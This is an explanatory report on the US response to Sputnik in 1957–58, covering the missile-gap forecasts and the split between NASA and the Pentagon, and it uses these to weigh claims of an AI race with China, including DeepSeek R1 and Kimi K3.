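# The US response to Sputnik as a model and a warning for AI policy

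## What the United States did after Sputnik, 1957–58

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Within a year the United States had founded a military research agency (the Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA, later renamed DARPA) and a civilian space agency (NASA). It had also passed the National Defense Education Act (NDEA), which funded student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science and languages. People who want a national AI agency, or a large program to train AI researchers, cite that year as evidence that an American government can build institutions quickly when alarmed by a rival. It is not obvious how much of this institution-building the alarm caused, or how well founded the alarm was.

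### The events in order

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 as part of the International Geophysical Year, a program in which nearly 70 countries had agreed to study the earth together between July 1957 and December 1958. The scientists planning it called for satellites in 1954, and both superpowers announced in 1955 that they would launch one. The American project was Vanguard, under the Naval Research Laboratory. Its first satellite was to weigh 3.5 pounds, while Sputnik 1 weighed about 184. The Soviet satellite was a 22-inch aluminum sphere with a beeping radio beacon, and it circled the earth every 96 minutes, according to the historian Roger Launius in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*.

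On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog, Laika. That month President Eisenhower made James Killian, the president of MIT, his first special assistant for science and technology. On 25 November Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, opened hearings on the country's defense and space programs. The White House badly wanted a success and invited the press to watch a Vanguard test on 6 December. The rocket rose about three feet, shook, and fell apart in flames.

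The Army put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958, using a plan from Wernher von Braun's team of German rocket engineers that Washington had never approved. The satellite carried a radiation counter built by the physicist James Van Allen, and its data revealed the radiation belts now named after him. A second Vanguard blew up at an altitude of four miles on 5 February, and another reached orbit on 17 March.

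The Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958. Congress passed the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA, and Eisenhower signed it on 29 July. The National Defense Education Act (NDEA) became law in September, and NASA opened on 1 October, three days before the first anniversary of Sputnik 1's launch.

### Why a satellite looked like a missile

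People feared the rocket that launched Sputnik, because a rocket that could put a 184-pound satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Soviets had used a modified intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and they had announced a successful test of the missile that August. In an article that the National Council for the Social Studies quotes, the Baltimore News-Post reported on 5 October that scientists close to the space program agreed that a country able to put a satellite into orbit could land an ICBM anywhere.

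Part of that inference was sound. In *The President's News Conference* (1957), held on 9 October, Eisenhower granted that the launch proved "a very powerful thrust in their rocketry". But a weapon must also survive re-entry and hit its target. Putting a satellite in orbit doesn't show that a country can do either, or how many missiles it has built.

According to American Heritage, reporters then reasoned that if the Americans could not orbit a satellite, they could not fire a warhead into the Soviet Union. This was wrong, because the Americans had deliberately separated their satellite and missile programs, while the Soviets ran theirs as one. Vanguard used its own rocket and never had the top priority that Eisenhower gave to ballistic missiles, so its delays did not mean that the ICBM was late. Tom Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*,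 traces much of the press alarm to this confusion. He also cites Killian's 28 December report to the president, which called American missile progress "impressive". Killian thought the country was probably behind because it had started later, but he did not consider its technology inferior. Many Americans believed until 1961 in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in ICBMs that did not exist.

Secrecy made all this harder to correct. Crowds gathered near Cape Canaveral to watch missile tests, but the government classified the results, so spectators could not tell whether a test had succeeded. On 21 October the trade magazine *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile launches for two years. Its readers learned that the Soviets were further along than they had supposed and that their own government had known. Clifford Furnas, a former Pentagon research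 chief, later told a House subcommittee that more openness would have given the public more confidence. By then the Defense Department had begun to release some test results.

### How alarmed the country was

Launius thinks "hysteria" is the only word that begins to describe the national mood, and he compares the shock to Pearl Harbor. The front pages support his view. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* both ran three-line headlines across all eight columns, which *American Heritage* compares to the D-Day headlines. *Newsweek* discarded 1.3 million copies of a cover about Detroit's new cars, and in mid-November *Life* published an article making the case for panic.

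Opinion polls, however, found limited alarm. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them at an October 1958 meeting recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). In an Opinion Research Corporation poll, 13 percent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level with the Soviets. In Gallup's polling in Washington and Chicago, half saw a blow to American prestige, but 60 percent expected the next great advance to be American. In Minnesota, 65 percent believed the United States could put up a satellite within 30 days, which was far too optimistic.

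Many people barely knew what had happened. Before the launch, about 17 percent of a Baltimore sample had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the figure hardly changed after weeks of newspaper diagrams. In Baltimore, 54 percent had no answer when asked how the Russians had done it. Officials had mistaken newspaper coverage for public opinion. Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it "occurred in Washington and not among the general public".

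Several of these samples covered a single city or state, and each pollster asked a different question, so the figures are only rough. American Heritage also reports that Gallup soon found half of all Americans convinced that the Soviets were ahead. This is largely consistent with Michael, since the first two groups in the Opinion Research Corporation's sample add up to 49 percent. About half the country thought it was behind, and most of that half expected to recover. Americans seem to have been worried rather than panicked. The journalist Samuel Lubell got much the same impression when he talked to people in New Jersey and sensed misgivings beneath their show of unconcern.

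The people raising the louder alarms had a stake in the matter. According to the historian Walter McDougall in *Shooting the Moon*, an aide wrote to Johnson that the issue, properly handled, would "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make him president. Richard Russell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, announced that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". Robert Hotz, the editor of *Aviation Week*, wrote a series of furious editorials saying that the country was losing a technological race through complacency. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers, warned that the Soviets would attack as soon as they had enough missiles. *Time* pointed out that Congress, which was now condemning Eisenhower for skimping on defense, had just cut his defense budget by some $2 billion.

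Partisanship does not fully explain the reaction. Styles Bridges, a Republican senator, drew the same military conclusion as Russell in more careful words, and Launius accepts that Johnson was really worried, even though the worry was also useful to him. Meanwhile, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was telling an American reporter that a rocket war would destroy the United States.

### What Eisenhower knew and wanted

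At the press conference of 9 October, Eisenhower said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". Much of the press took this as complacency from a president already known for playing golf. He said the same in private. *The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA* (William Finan, 2023) quotes notes of a closed meeting on 15 October at which Eisenhower told scientists that he was not concerned about the Soviets beating the United States in satellites.

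Eisenhower had reasons that the public could not see, including advance warning. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) lists two National Intelligence Estimates, the joint written judgements of the US intelligence agencies. In December 1955 the agencies judged that the Soviets could have a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could launch one before the end of the year. The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, which has an interest in showing that the agency did not fail. But the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October support its account. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told the council that the launch had been no surprise, and the minutes record no objection.

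Dulles also reported that American intelligence had seen fewer heavy bombers on Soviet airfields than it had expected. The U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the pictures persuaded Eisenhower that the United States was the stronger nuclear power. He could not tell the reporters this because the flights were secret.

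Eisenhower also worried about cost. He told the press that the government was already spending $5.2 billion a year on military research and development, before buying any weapons. Arthur Larson, who ran the US Information Agency, asked the council whether the country should aim to be first at the next breakthrough, perhaps a manned satellite or a trip to the moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not set up a vast program of basic research and try to outdo the Russians in every part of it. According to the U.S. State Department's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting*, he told congressional leaders that a country can do almost anything for one year, but defense was a long-term problem.

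Eisenhower's other aim was to establish that satellites could legally pass over other countries, so that American reconnaissance satellites could later fly over the Soviet Union. An aircraft that crosses a foreign border without permission violates that country's airspace, but in 1957 no one had settled whether a satellite did too. A harmless scientific satellite was a good way to set the precedent, but Sputnik set it first, flying over nearly every nation on earth without a protest from any of them. According to NASA's monograph on its own origins, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", and Eisenhower went on to ask about a reconnaissance satellite.

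Eisenhower misjudged the importance of prestige, despite being warned. Richard Bissell of the CIA had urged in 1954 that the United States launch first for prestige. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, then a presidential assistant, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". The administration still chose Vanguard that autumn. Vanguard carried better instruments and had no secrets to expose, but two stages of its rocket were still under development. Ryan and Keeley say that the Army's rival proposal, which used the existing Redstone rocket, would have been ready a year sooner, in 1957.

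Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported a severe blow to American prestige and allies worried about the military balance. Eisenhower hedged on 8 October by asking that the Army be ordered to ready a rocket. Two days later he told the council that everyone should say the country had a good plan and would stick to it. The order to the Army took a month to reach its rocket center in Alabama.

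### What already existed and what was new

Much of the US response in 1958 extended work that had begun before Sputnik's launch. The clearest example is NASA, which was built around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian research body that Congress had created in 1915.

| Field | Before October 1957 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Vanguard, approved in 1955, with a budget that had grown from $22 million to $110 million; an Army plan without approval | Approval for the Army plan, which became Explorer 1; extra money for Vanguard |
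| Civilian research | NACA, with about 8,000 staff and some space research | NASA, built on NACA, with a head appointed by the president and space missions of its own |
| Military research | Separate and often rival Army, Navy and Air Force programs | ARPA, a new agency inside the Pentagon |
| Education | Bills for federal student aid in Congress | The NDEA |
| Science advice | A part-time committee of scientists | Killian, with an office in the White House and regular access to the president |

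ARPA had the least existing organization to build on. NASA could open two months after the president signed the law because NACA's laboratories and engineers were already at work. A proposal that cites NASA as an agency built in under a year leaves out NACA's 43 years of operation.

It is also unclear how far public pressure forced Eisenhower to create a space agency. Launius writes that he resisted plans for one through the winter and gave in on 4 February 1958, when he asked his science advisers to draw up a proposal. Finan dates the decision earlier, writing that Killian recommended a separate civilian agency by mid-December and Eisenhower agreed without announcing it. Finan is not neutral, since his father ran the Budget Bureau team that drafted the bill, but he draws on his father's papers and Killian's own account. By his dating, Eisenhower had settled the main question within a few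 weeks of Johnson's first hearing.

### The phrase "Sputnik moment"

A Sputnik moment is a rival's visible technical success that people take as proof that their own country has fallen behind. They can be wrong, or right about one technology and wrong about another, as they were in 1957. Commentators have since applied the phrase to supercomputers, gene editing and AI. One of their examples is the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, over the Go champion Lee Sedol, after which China sped up its own AI work.

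Some writers on AI policy treat the US response to Sputnik as a model, and others treat it as a warning. *Can America meet its next Sputnik moment?* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treated it as a model for technology competition with China in general. The paper called on the government to act with the energy it had shown after Sputnik, and cited NASA, research funding and science education. It also cited a rise of almost 500 percent in NASA's budget between 1961 and 1964, but that increase followed President Kennedy's decision to go to the moon, which came three years after the laws of 1958. Other writers see a warning because fear of Soviet missiles went well beyond the evidence, and a government that overestimates a rival's AI may likewise race to overcome a lead that does not exist.

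## Judging how far ahead a rival is

American intelligence agencies spent four years forecasting how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have by the early 1960s. The government has since declassified the forecasts, along with a count of the missiles the Soviets actually built. Most of the forecasts for mid-1961 were between 50 and 500 missiles, while the actual count was four.

### The forecasts and the count

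An early alarm came from a civil defense committee chaired by H. Rowan Gaither. More than ninety people took part, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's historians. The National Security Council had authorized a study of fallout shelters, but the report it received on 7 November 1957 went much further. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to attack with ICBMs, and that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, would then be "almost completely vulnerable" under existing programs. It described the next two years as critical.

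A month later, in a special National Intelligence Estimate, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957), the agencies said they expected the Soviets to have up to 10 prototype ICBMs at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviets could have 100 about a year after those first missiles, and 500 two or at most three years after them. The agencies knew of only four launches from the new long-range test site, two of which had carried the Sputniks. They said they had "arbitrarily defined" 500 missiles as a substantial force.

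The next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (CIA, 1958), moved the dates back a little. A footnote explained that 100 and 500 were measures of Soviet capacity, and not estimates of how many missiles the Soviets probably wanted or would have. Only in February 1960, in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (CIA, 1960), did the agencies forecast the force they thought the Soviets would probably build. Their forecasts for mid-1961 changed as follows:

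| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 (capacity) | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| August 1958 | up to 500 (capacity) | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | no separate figure |
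| Later count | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first two rows count missiles at launch sites and the others count launchers. The August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (CIA, 1961). The June 1961 figures and the later count are in a CIA history reprinted by Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. That history also allows a check on the February 1960 forecast for each year:

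| Launchers in the middle of | Majority forecast | Air Force forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

Inter-service rivalry can't be the whole explanation for the missile gap, because nearly everyone was wrong about 1961, by a factor of 35 to 50. The Air Force, which people often blame for the gap, gave a figure for mid-1961 in February 1960 that fell inside the majority's range. Its forecasts rose well above the others only for later years.

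### Why the agencies were wrong for so long

The number 500 first appeared in a forecast of bombers. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed the Soviets had built about twice that many. They estimated the factory's floor space, assumed two shifts and a second plant, and forecast roughly 500 bombers within a few years. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers on photographed planes and found that the factory was building in batches of five, not ten. After Sputnik, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, Air Force analysts essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500.

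The analysts kept the figure of 500 missiles because they believed the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American nuclear forces in a surprise attack, which would take about that many. So they treated a Soviet ability to build 500 missiles as a plan to build them, despite the footnotes.

In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. This was a better basis for an estimate, but to the senators the change looked like a trick. A week later Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by asking the CIA's Allen Dulles to explain it. The new estimate was still far too high. The agencies had no evidence of what Soviet leaders had decided, so they inferred Soviet goals partly by calculating how many missiles an attack on the US Strategic Air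 Command's bases would need.

The CIA later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviets had chosen to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model. The first ICBM, the R-7, was the rocket that had launched Sputnik. It was powerful and reliable but a poor weapon, because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long and its launch pads were expensive. The missiles also took hours to prepare, according to NTI's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome*, a history of the first Soviet ICBM base. The satellite launches had shown the rocket's strengths but not these drawbacks.

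Some evidence suggested that the forecasts were too high, but people disagreed about how to read it. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told Dulles that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, and concluded that the CIA was missing some. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential hopes, took the same complaint to Eisenhower. Over the following months, Dulles's staff reluctantly came to believe that the CIA had counted correctly and the forecasts were wrong.

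Evidence against a large Soviet missile force kept accumulating. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen anything like that. In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (CIA), the Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were overestimating because they rejected negative evidence as insufficient. His colleagues had a reasonable argument, since American spy planes had not covered much of the country. But a forecaster who blames poor coverage whenever a suspected site turns out to be empty can keep the same estimate indefinitely.

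Agencies also had money at stake. A large Soviet missile force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would run. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same budget and gained from low estimates of Soviet missiles. Analysts at the CIA and the Air Force discounted the low estimates for that reason, and because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Yet the Army and Navy came closest to the truth. If an agency gains from an estimate, that is a good reason to ask for the evidence behind it, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

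Secrecy kept the people who might have corrected the error from seeing the evidence. Congress did not know about the U-2 flights, and Symington and his allies heard mainly the Air Force's figures. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving National Intelligence Estimates after 1958, just before the forecasts began to fall. Its analysts tested their conclusions against what they thought were cautious assumptions of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, unaware that some agencies expected only 50. Nikita Khrushchev lied in February 1959 when he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June presented his claim as fact.

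John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. He could cite official estimates, because the forecast for mid-1961 had hardly changed by election day. It is still unclear whether he believed in the gap or merely found it useful, as Haydn Belfield notes in *Are you really in a race?* (2022).

### How satellite photographs ended the gap

To disprove the forecast, the agencies had to show that there were no missiles across a huge country, which meant photographing most of the places where missiles could be. The U-2 could not do this. In May 1960 the Soviets shot one down on its way to photograph Plesetsk, the one place where they did have operational ICBMs, and the flights stopped.

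The CIA's Corona satellites took over, with their first success in August 1960 on the fourteenth attempt. That mission returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. By the summer of 1961 analysts had learned that missile bases looked much like those at the test range, so they knew what to search for. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had already told them in the spring that the missile gap was a hoax, but his word alone had not been enough to convince them.

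In September the agencies issued *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (CIA, 1961), which cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They now had good photographic coverage of more than half of the areas where launchers were most likely to be. The Air Force disagreed and put the number at about 50. The same photographs confirmed that the agencies had been roughly right about medium-range missiles. The Soviets had 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviet Union had a serious missile force, but most of it could not reach the United States.

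By then the United States had about 40 operational ICBMs and was building many more. After Sputnik it had started or sped up about a dozen nuclear attack programs, including the Minuteman ICBM and the Polaris submarine missile. The 1961 correction did not stop them, and the Air Force eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11-4-63* (CIA, 1963) reported that the agencies saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers. But by 1972 the Soviets had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, according to *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (CIA, 1972).

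Belfield thinks the false alarm may have brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. This claim seems too strong for development, because the United States had given ballistic missiles top priority before Sputnik and was testing Atlas by June 1957. It is more plausible for stockpiling. The later Soviet buildup may have been partly a response to American missiles, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

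### The warning for AI, and the reply

Belfield wrote his essay for people who work on AI risk. He worried that they would come to believe a rival, probably China, had a real chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They might then support a crash program of their own, and find out too late that the rival had never started one. His main example besides the missile gap is the Manhattan Project. Scientists joined it because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany decided against a crash program in 1942. Belfield advises researchers to find out whether a race exists before they join it, and to be suspicious when someone says the evidence is secret.

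Belfield and Christian Ruhl repeated the warning in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They argued that talk of an "AI gap" with China was overheated because the United States and its allies dominated chip supply, influential research and talent. These inputs are useful evidence of what a country can build, but they don't establish how good its models are. Chinese models have since come much closer to American ones than the 2022 article might lead a reader to expect.

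In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that Chinese labs are close behind. But they argue that AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy each other's advances, so a lead is worth having but seldom lasts. They also note that the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race" and that industry lobbyists cited China when they argued for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. As with the Air Force, the lobbyists' interest in saying that China is close is a reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence that China is far behind.

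Arbel and Tokson concede that a lead might last if AI systems became good enough to improve themselves. They doubt it would, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. But if AI speeds up AI research enough, a three-month lead could matter far more than it would in most industries.

A reader named Christian raised a good objection to the missile gap analogy itself, commenting under Belfield's essay that it relied on hindsight. In 1957 nobody outside the Soviet leadership could know what the Soviets would decide, and the worst case was very bad. In February 1960 the agencies calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would almost certainly let the Soviets severely damage SAC's bases. Belfield agreed that what Americans did around 1957 to 1959 was defensible, but said that the failure to stop in 1961 was more telling. Another commenter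 pointed out that Belfield had chosen two cases of overestimation and given little space to the opposite error, such as the American belief that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when they needed only four years. Belfield replied that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake is more common.

The missile gap suggests starting with measures that are useful whether or not an alarm is true, though it is not evidence that the next alarm will be false. The Gaither panel wanted early-warning systems and bombers ready to take off within minutes, which would have made Strategic Air Command safer whether the Soviets had 50 missiles or 500. Better security at AI companies is similarly useful today, because it makes theft harder whether the rival is level or a year behind.

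### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Many people concluded that China had caught up, and had done so for about $6 million.

The conclusion that DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI was partly right. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and programming, and it came out about four months after o1's release in September 2024. But OpenAI had already published results for a stronger model, o3, in December. The training cost quoted for R1 was misleading because it covered only the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek had stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

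Following is also easier than leading. Arbel and Tokson point out that competitors learned from o1 that the approach worked, even though OpenAI kept its methods secret. Labs can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, though it competes with them and so has an interest in making the charge. If the charge is true, part of China's speed depends on having American models to copy, and that part would not by itself put a Chinese lab in the lead.

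The phrase returned in July 2026 with Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, another of the companies Anthropic accused. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Outsiders can test it themselves, so the claim is much easier to check than one about Soviet missiles. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He calculated that the best open-weight model, a later Kimi called K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind them.

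The same calculation therefore supports two conclusions, that China leads in open-weight models and that its best open-weight model trails the best American products. The gap also varies by skill. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Comparing open models with closed ones is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States.

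Public comparisons also leave out models that a lab has finished but not released. The public could not use OpenAI's o3 until April 2025, so for three months a comparison of released models would have shown R1 nearly level with OpenAI's best full-size reasoning model, although OpenAI already had a better one. If American labs hold their models back for longer than Chinese labs do, public comparisons make the American lead look smaller than it is. A secret Chinese model would make the lead look larger than it is. Satellites cannot photograph a secret model, but Belfield suggests watching for indirect signs, such as leading researchers who stop publishing, large new concentrations of computing power and unexplained government spending.

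### Questions to ask when someone claims that a rival is ahead

- What is the rival ahead in, and is that the thing people fear? A rocket that can launch a satellite may be a poor weapon, and a high benchmark score may say little about cyberattacks.
- Does the claim describe what the rival has, what it could build, or what it has decided to build?
- If the claim were true, what else would be visible by now? Has anyone looked, and what finding would make the claimant lower the number?
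- How much of the evidence comes from the rival's own announcements?
- Who gains if people believe the figure? Who has seen the same evidence and disagrees?
- How did the same people's last forecast turn out? Eisenhower asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him more confident in resisting the missile gap.
- Does the comparison include unreleased systems on both sides?
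- Would the proposed response still be worth its cost if the claim proved false, and who could stop it?

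## Deciding which agency runs the work

By the start of 1958 the Army, Navy and Air Force were all working on space projects. Eisenhower could leave the work with them, gather it into ARPA, or ask Congress for a civilian agency. He did some of each. ARPA took charge of the space projects in February, NASA took over the civilian ones from October, and the Air Force got most of the military ones over the next two years.

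### The arguments in 1958

The Pentagon had a practical case for keeping control. It already had the launch sites, and it or its contractors employed most of the rocket engineers. General John Medaris, who ran the Army's missile program, told a House committee that splitting the work would require more coordination between departments. Defense officials expected this to slow the effort to catch up. According to Finan, they wanted any civilian agency to do basic research under their control, much as NACA had long helped them with aircraft.

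In a memo of 30 December 1957, Killian, the president's science adviser, thought it unwise for a new agency to have its own test sites when the Pentagon already had them (reprinted in Portree, *NASA's Origins and the Dawn of the Space Age*, 1998). But he also reported that many scientists strongly opposed military control. They feared that the Pentagon would pay only for research with a military use, and that other countries would regard everything Americans did in space as military. Killian suggested that the Pentagon could either set up a space laboratory with a very broad charter, like the nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos, or keep to military work and leave basic research to NACA.

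This memo and the notes of a meeting on 4 February, which Portree also reprints, are hard to reconcile with Finan's view that Eisenhower had settled the question by mid-December. At the meeting, Eisenhower told Republican leaders that the Defense Department should have priority for the present, and that it could carry out non-military projects on the orders of a scientific group. Vice President Nixon replied that a separate agency would look better abroad. Eisenhower may well have favored civilian control in principle by December, but he doesn't seem to have settled on an agency until March.

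On 5 March Killian, Nelson Rockefeller and the budget director recommended building the agency around NACA, and Eisenhower approved the plan that day. NACA was civilian, had $300 million worth of laboratories, and was used to working with the armed services. The advisers thought the Defense Department was overloaded and might neglect science. Some senators wanted to use the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the nuclear program, but it knew little about building spacecraft. Senator Hubert Humphrey and others had proposed a Department of Science and Technology, which would have taken too long to set up. According to *Eisenhower and Advisers Plan a Civilian Space Agency*, a record by Eisenhower's staff secretary, Goodpaster (1958), ARPA would oversee military space work, while NASA would hold the dominant position and report directly to the president.

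The scientists had wanted a board to run the new agency, like the one that ran NACA. The Budget Bureau insisted on a single head. Finan's father, speaking for the bureau, told senators that the president and Congress needed one person they could hold responsible for any failure.

The White House kept the Pentagon out of drafting the bill because it expected delay and demands for drastic changes. It then gave the Pentagon less than a week to comment. Members of Congress complained about this and worried that the bill neglected the military's role. Lyndon Johnson's support mattered because he was willing to overrule colleagues who wanted the Pentagon to run everything.

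### The Space Act's dividing rule

Section 102 of the Space Act (NASA, *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)*, 1958) put a civilian agency in charge of American space activities, except for those "peculiar to or primarily associated with the development of weapons systems", military operations or national defense. The Defense Department would direct those, along with the research they needed. When it was unclear which agency should direct a project, the president would decide.

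Congress divided the work by purpose, not technology, so the same rocket could belong to either side, depending on what it carried and why. Congress also told the two sides to share discoveries, and told NASA to publish its results as widely as practicable and appropriate.

Congress added two bodies to help coordinate the work. The House wanted a liaison committee with equal numbers from NASA and the Pentagon. The Senate wanted a strong policy board, which Eisenhower opposed because he thought it would take some of his authority. Johnson met him on 7 July 1958 and suggested that the president chair the board himself, and Eisenhower agreed. The resulting Space Council could only advise. If NASA and the Pentagon still disagreed, either could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final.

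Finan reports that the liaison committee helped little and that the council fell out of use within a few years, so disputes went to the president anyway. One of the first was over who should put an American in orbit. The Air Force had asked ARPA for $133 million to do it, and NACA's engineers were designing their own capsule. The rule didn't clearly settle the question, since an astronaut could be an explorer or a military observer. Eisenhower gave the job to NASA in August 1958.

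The dividing rule itself has lasted much longer. The U.S. Code (2009) still had it in nearly the same words half a century later.

### What moved to NASA

The Space Act abolished NACA and gave everything it owned to NASA. It also let the president transfer related work from other agencies for four years. Until the end of 1958 he only had to report each transfer to Congress, but after that Congress could block one. Portree gives the main moves:

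| From | What NASA received | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NACA | Five research sites and about 8,000 staff | October 1958 |
| Navy | The Vanguard project, its staff and $25 million in unspent money | November 1958 |
| ARPA | The Pioneer moon probes | November 1958 |
| Army | The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California | December 1958 |
| Army | Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Alabama, with its Saturn rocket | July 1960 |

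NASA started with a budget of about $340 million, more than three times NACA's. Many of the Vanguard engineers who joined NASA stayed at their old desks until it opened a center in Maryland in early 1960.

The Army fought the transfers, partly through the press. Eisenhower transferred the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to NASA by executive order, but he left von Braun's team with the Army on condition that it also worked for NASA. NASA waited 21 months for the team that later built its moon rocket. The Pentagon was right that dividing the work would cause friction, but its own side caused much of that friction.

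### Where the separation was incomplete

The memo of 5 March listed spy satellites among the projects that would stay under military control rather than move to NASA, and the Air Force and the CIA ran them in secret. NASA's open program made the secrecy easier to maintain, because the United States could point to it when describing its work in space as peaceful.

NASA also helped the intelligence agencies directly. After the Soviets shot down a U-2 in 1960, NASA put out a false story about a missing weather research plane. Documents that the historian James David obtained, released with the National Security Archive's *Spies and Shuttles* (2015), show that NASA supplied cover stories for secret operations and monitored Soviet missile tests. According to *Strategic Studies Quarterly*'s review of his book, *Spies and Shuttles*, David concluded that NASA's program wasn't always as open and peaceful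 as the law required.

The civilian and military programs also shared hardware. The Air Force's first space rockets were converted missiles, and they carried military, intelligence and civilian payloads (David Spires, *Assured Access*, 2021). John Glenn went into orbit in 1962 on a modified Atlas ICBM, in a capsule built by McDonnell, which also made fighter planes for the Navy. Dwayne Day finds in *Invitation to Struggle* that civilian and military officials competed over policy but cooperated remarkably well in daily operations.

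In other ways, NASA really was separate from the Pentagon. It had its own budget and goals, it announced its launches in advance, and its failures were public. Its scientists could publish their results and work with foreigners. An AI agency could have these freedoms even if it used the same chips and contractors as the Pentagon.

On 28 August 2025, President Trump put NASA in a national-security category, but only for the purposes of labor law. In his order, *Further Exclusions from the Federal Labor-Management Relations Program*, he determined that the listed agencies have "as a primary function intelligence, counterintelligence, investigative, or national security work". The order doesn't specify which of these NASA does. The list also includes the National Weather Service and the units that operate federal hydropower plants. The order excluded them all from the law that gives federal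 employees collective bargaining rights. About 53 percent of NASA's workforce had belonged to a bargaining unit, according to a Space.com article, *NASA employees fear worsening conditions*.

The order doesn't mention the Space Act, move any program to the Pentagon or change what NASA may publish, so it is weak evidence that civilian space work has become military. But it does show that a president can classify a civilian agency as doing national-security work without a new law. A founding statute may therefore not be enough to keep an AI agency civilian.

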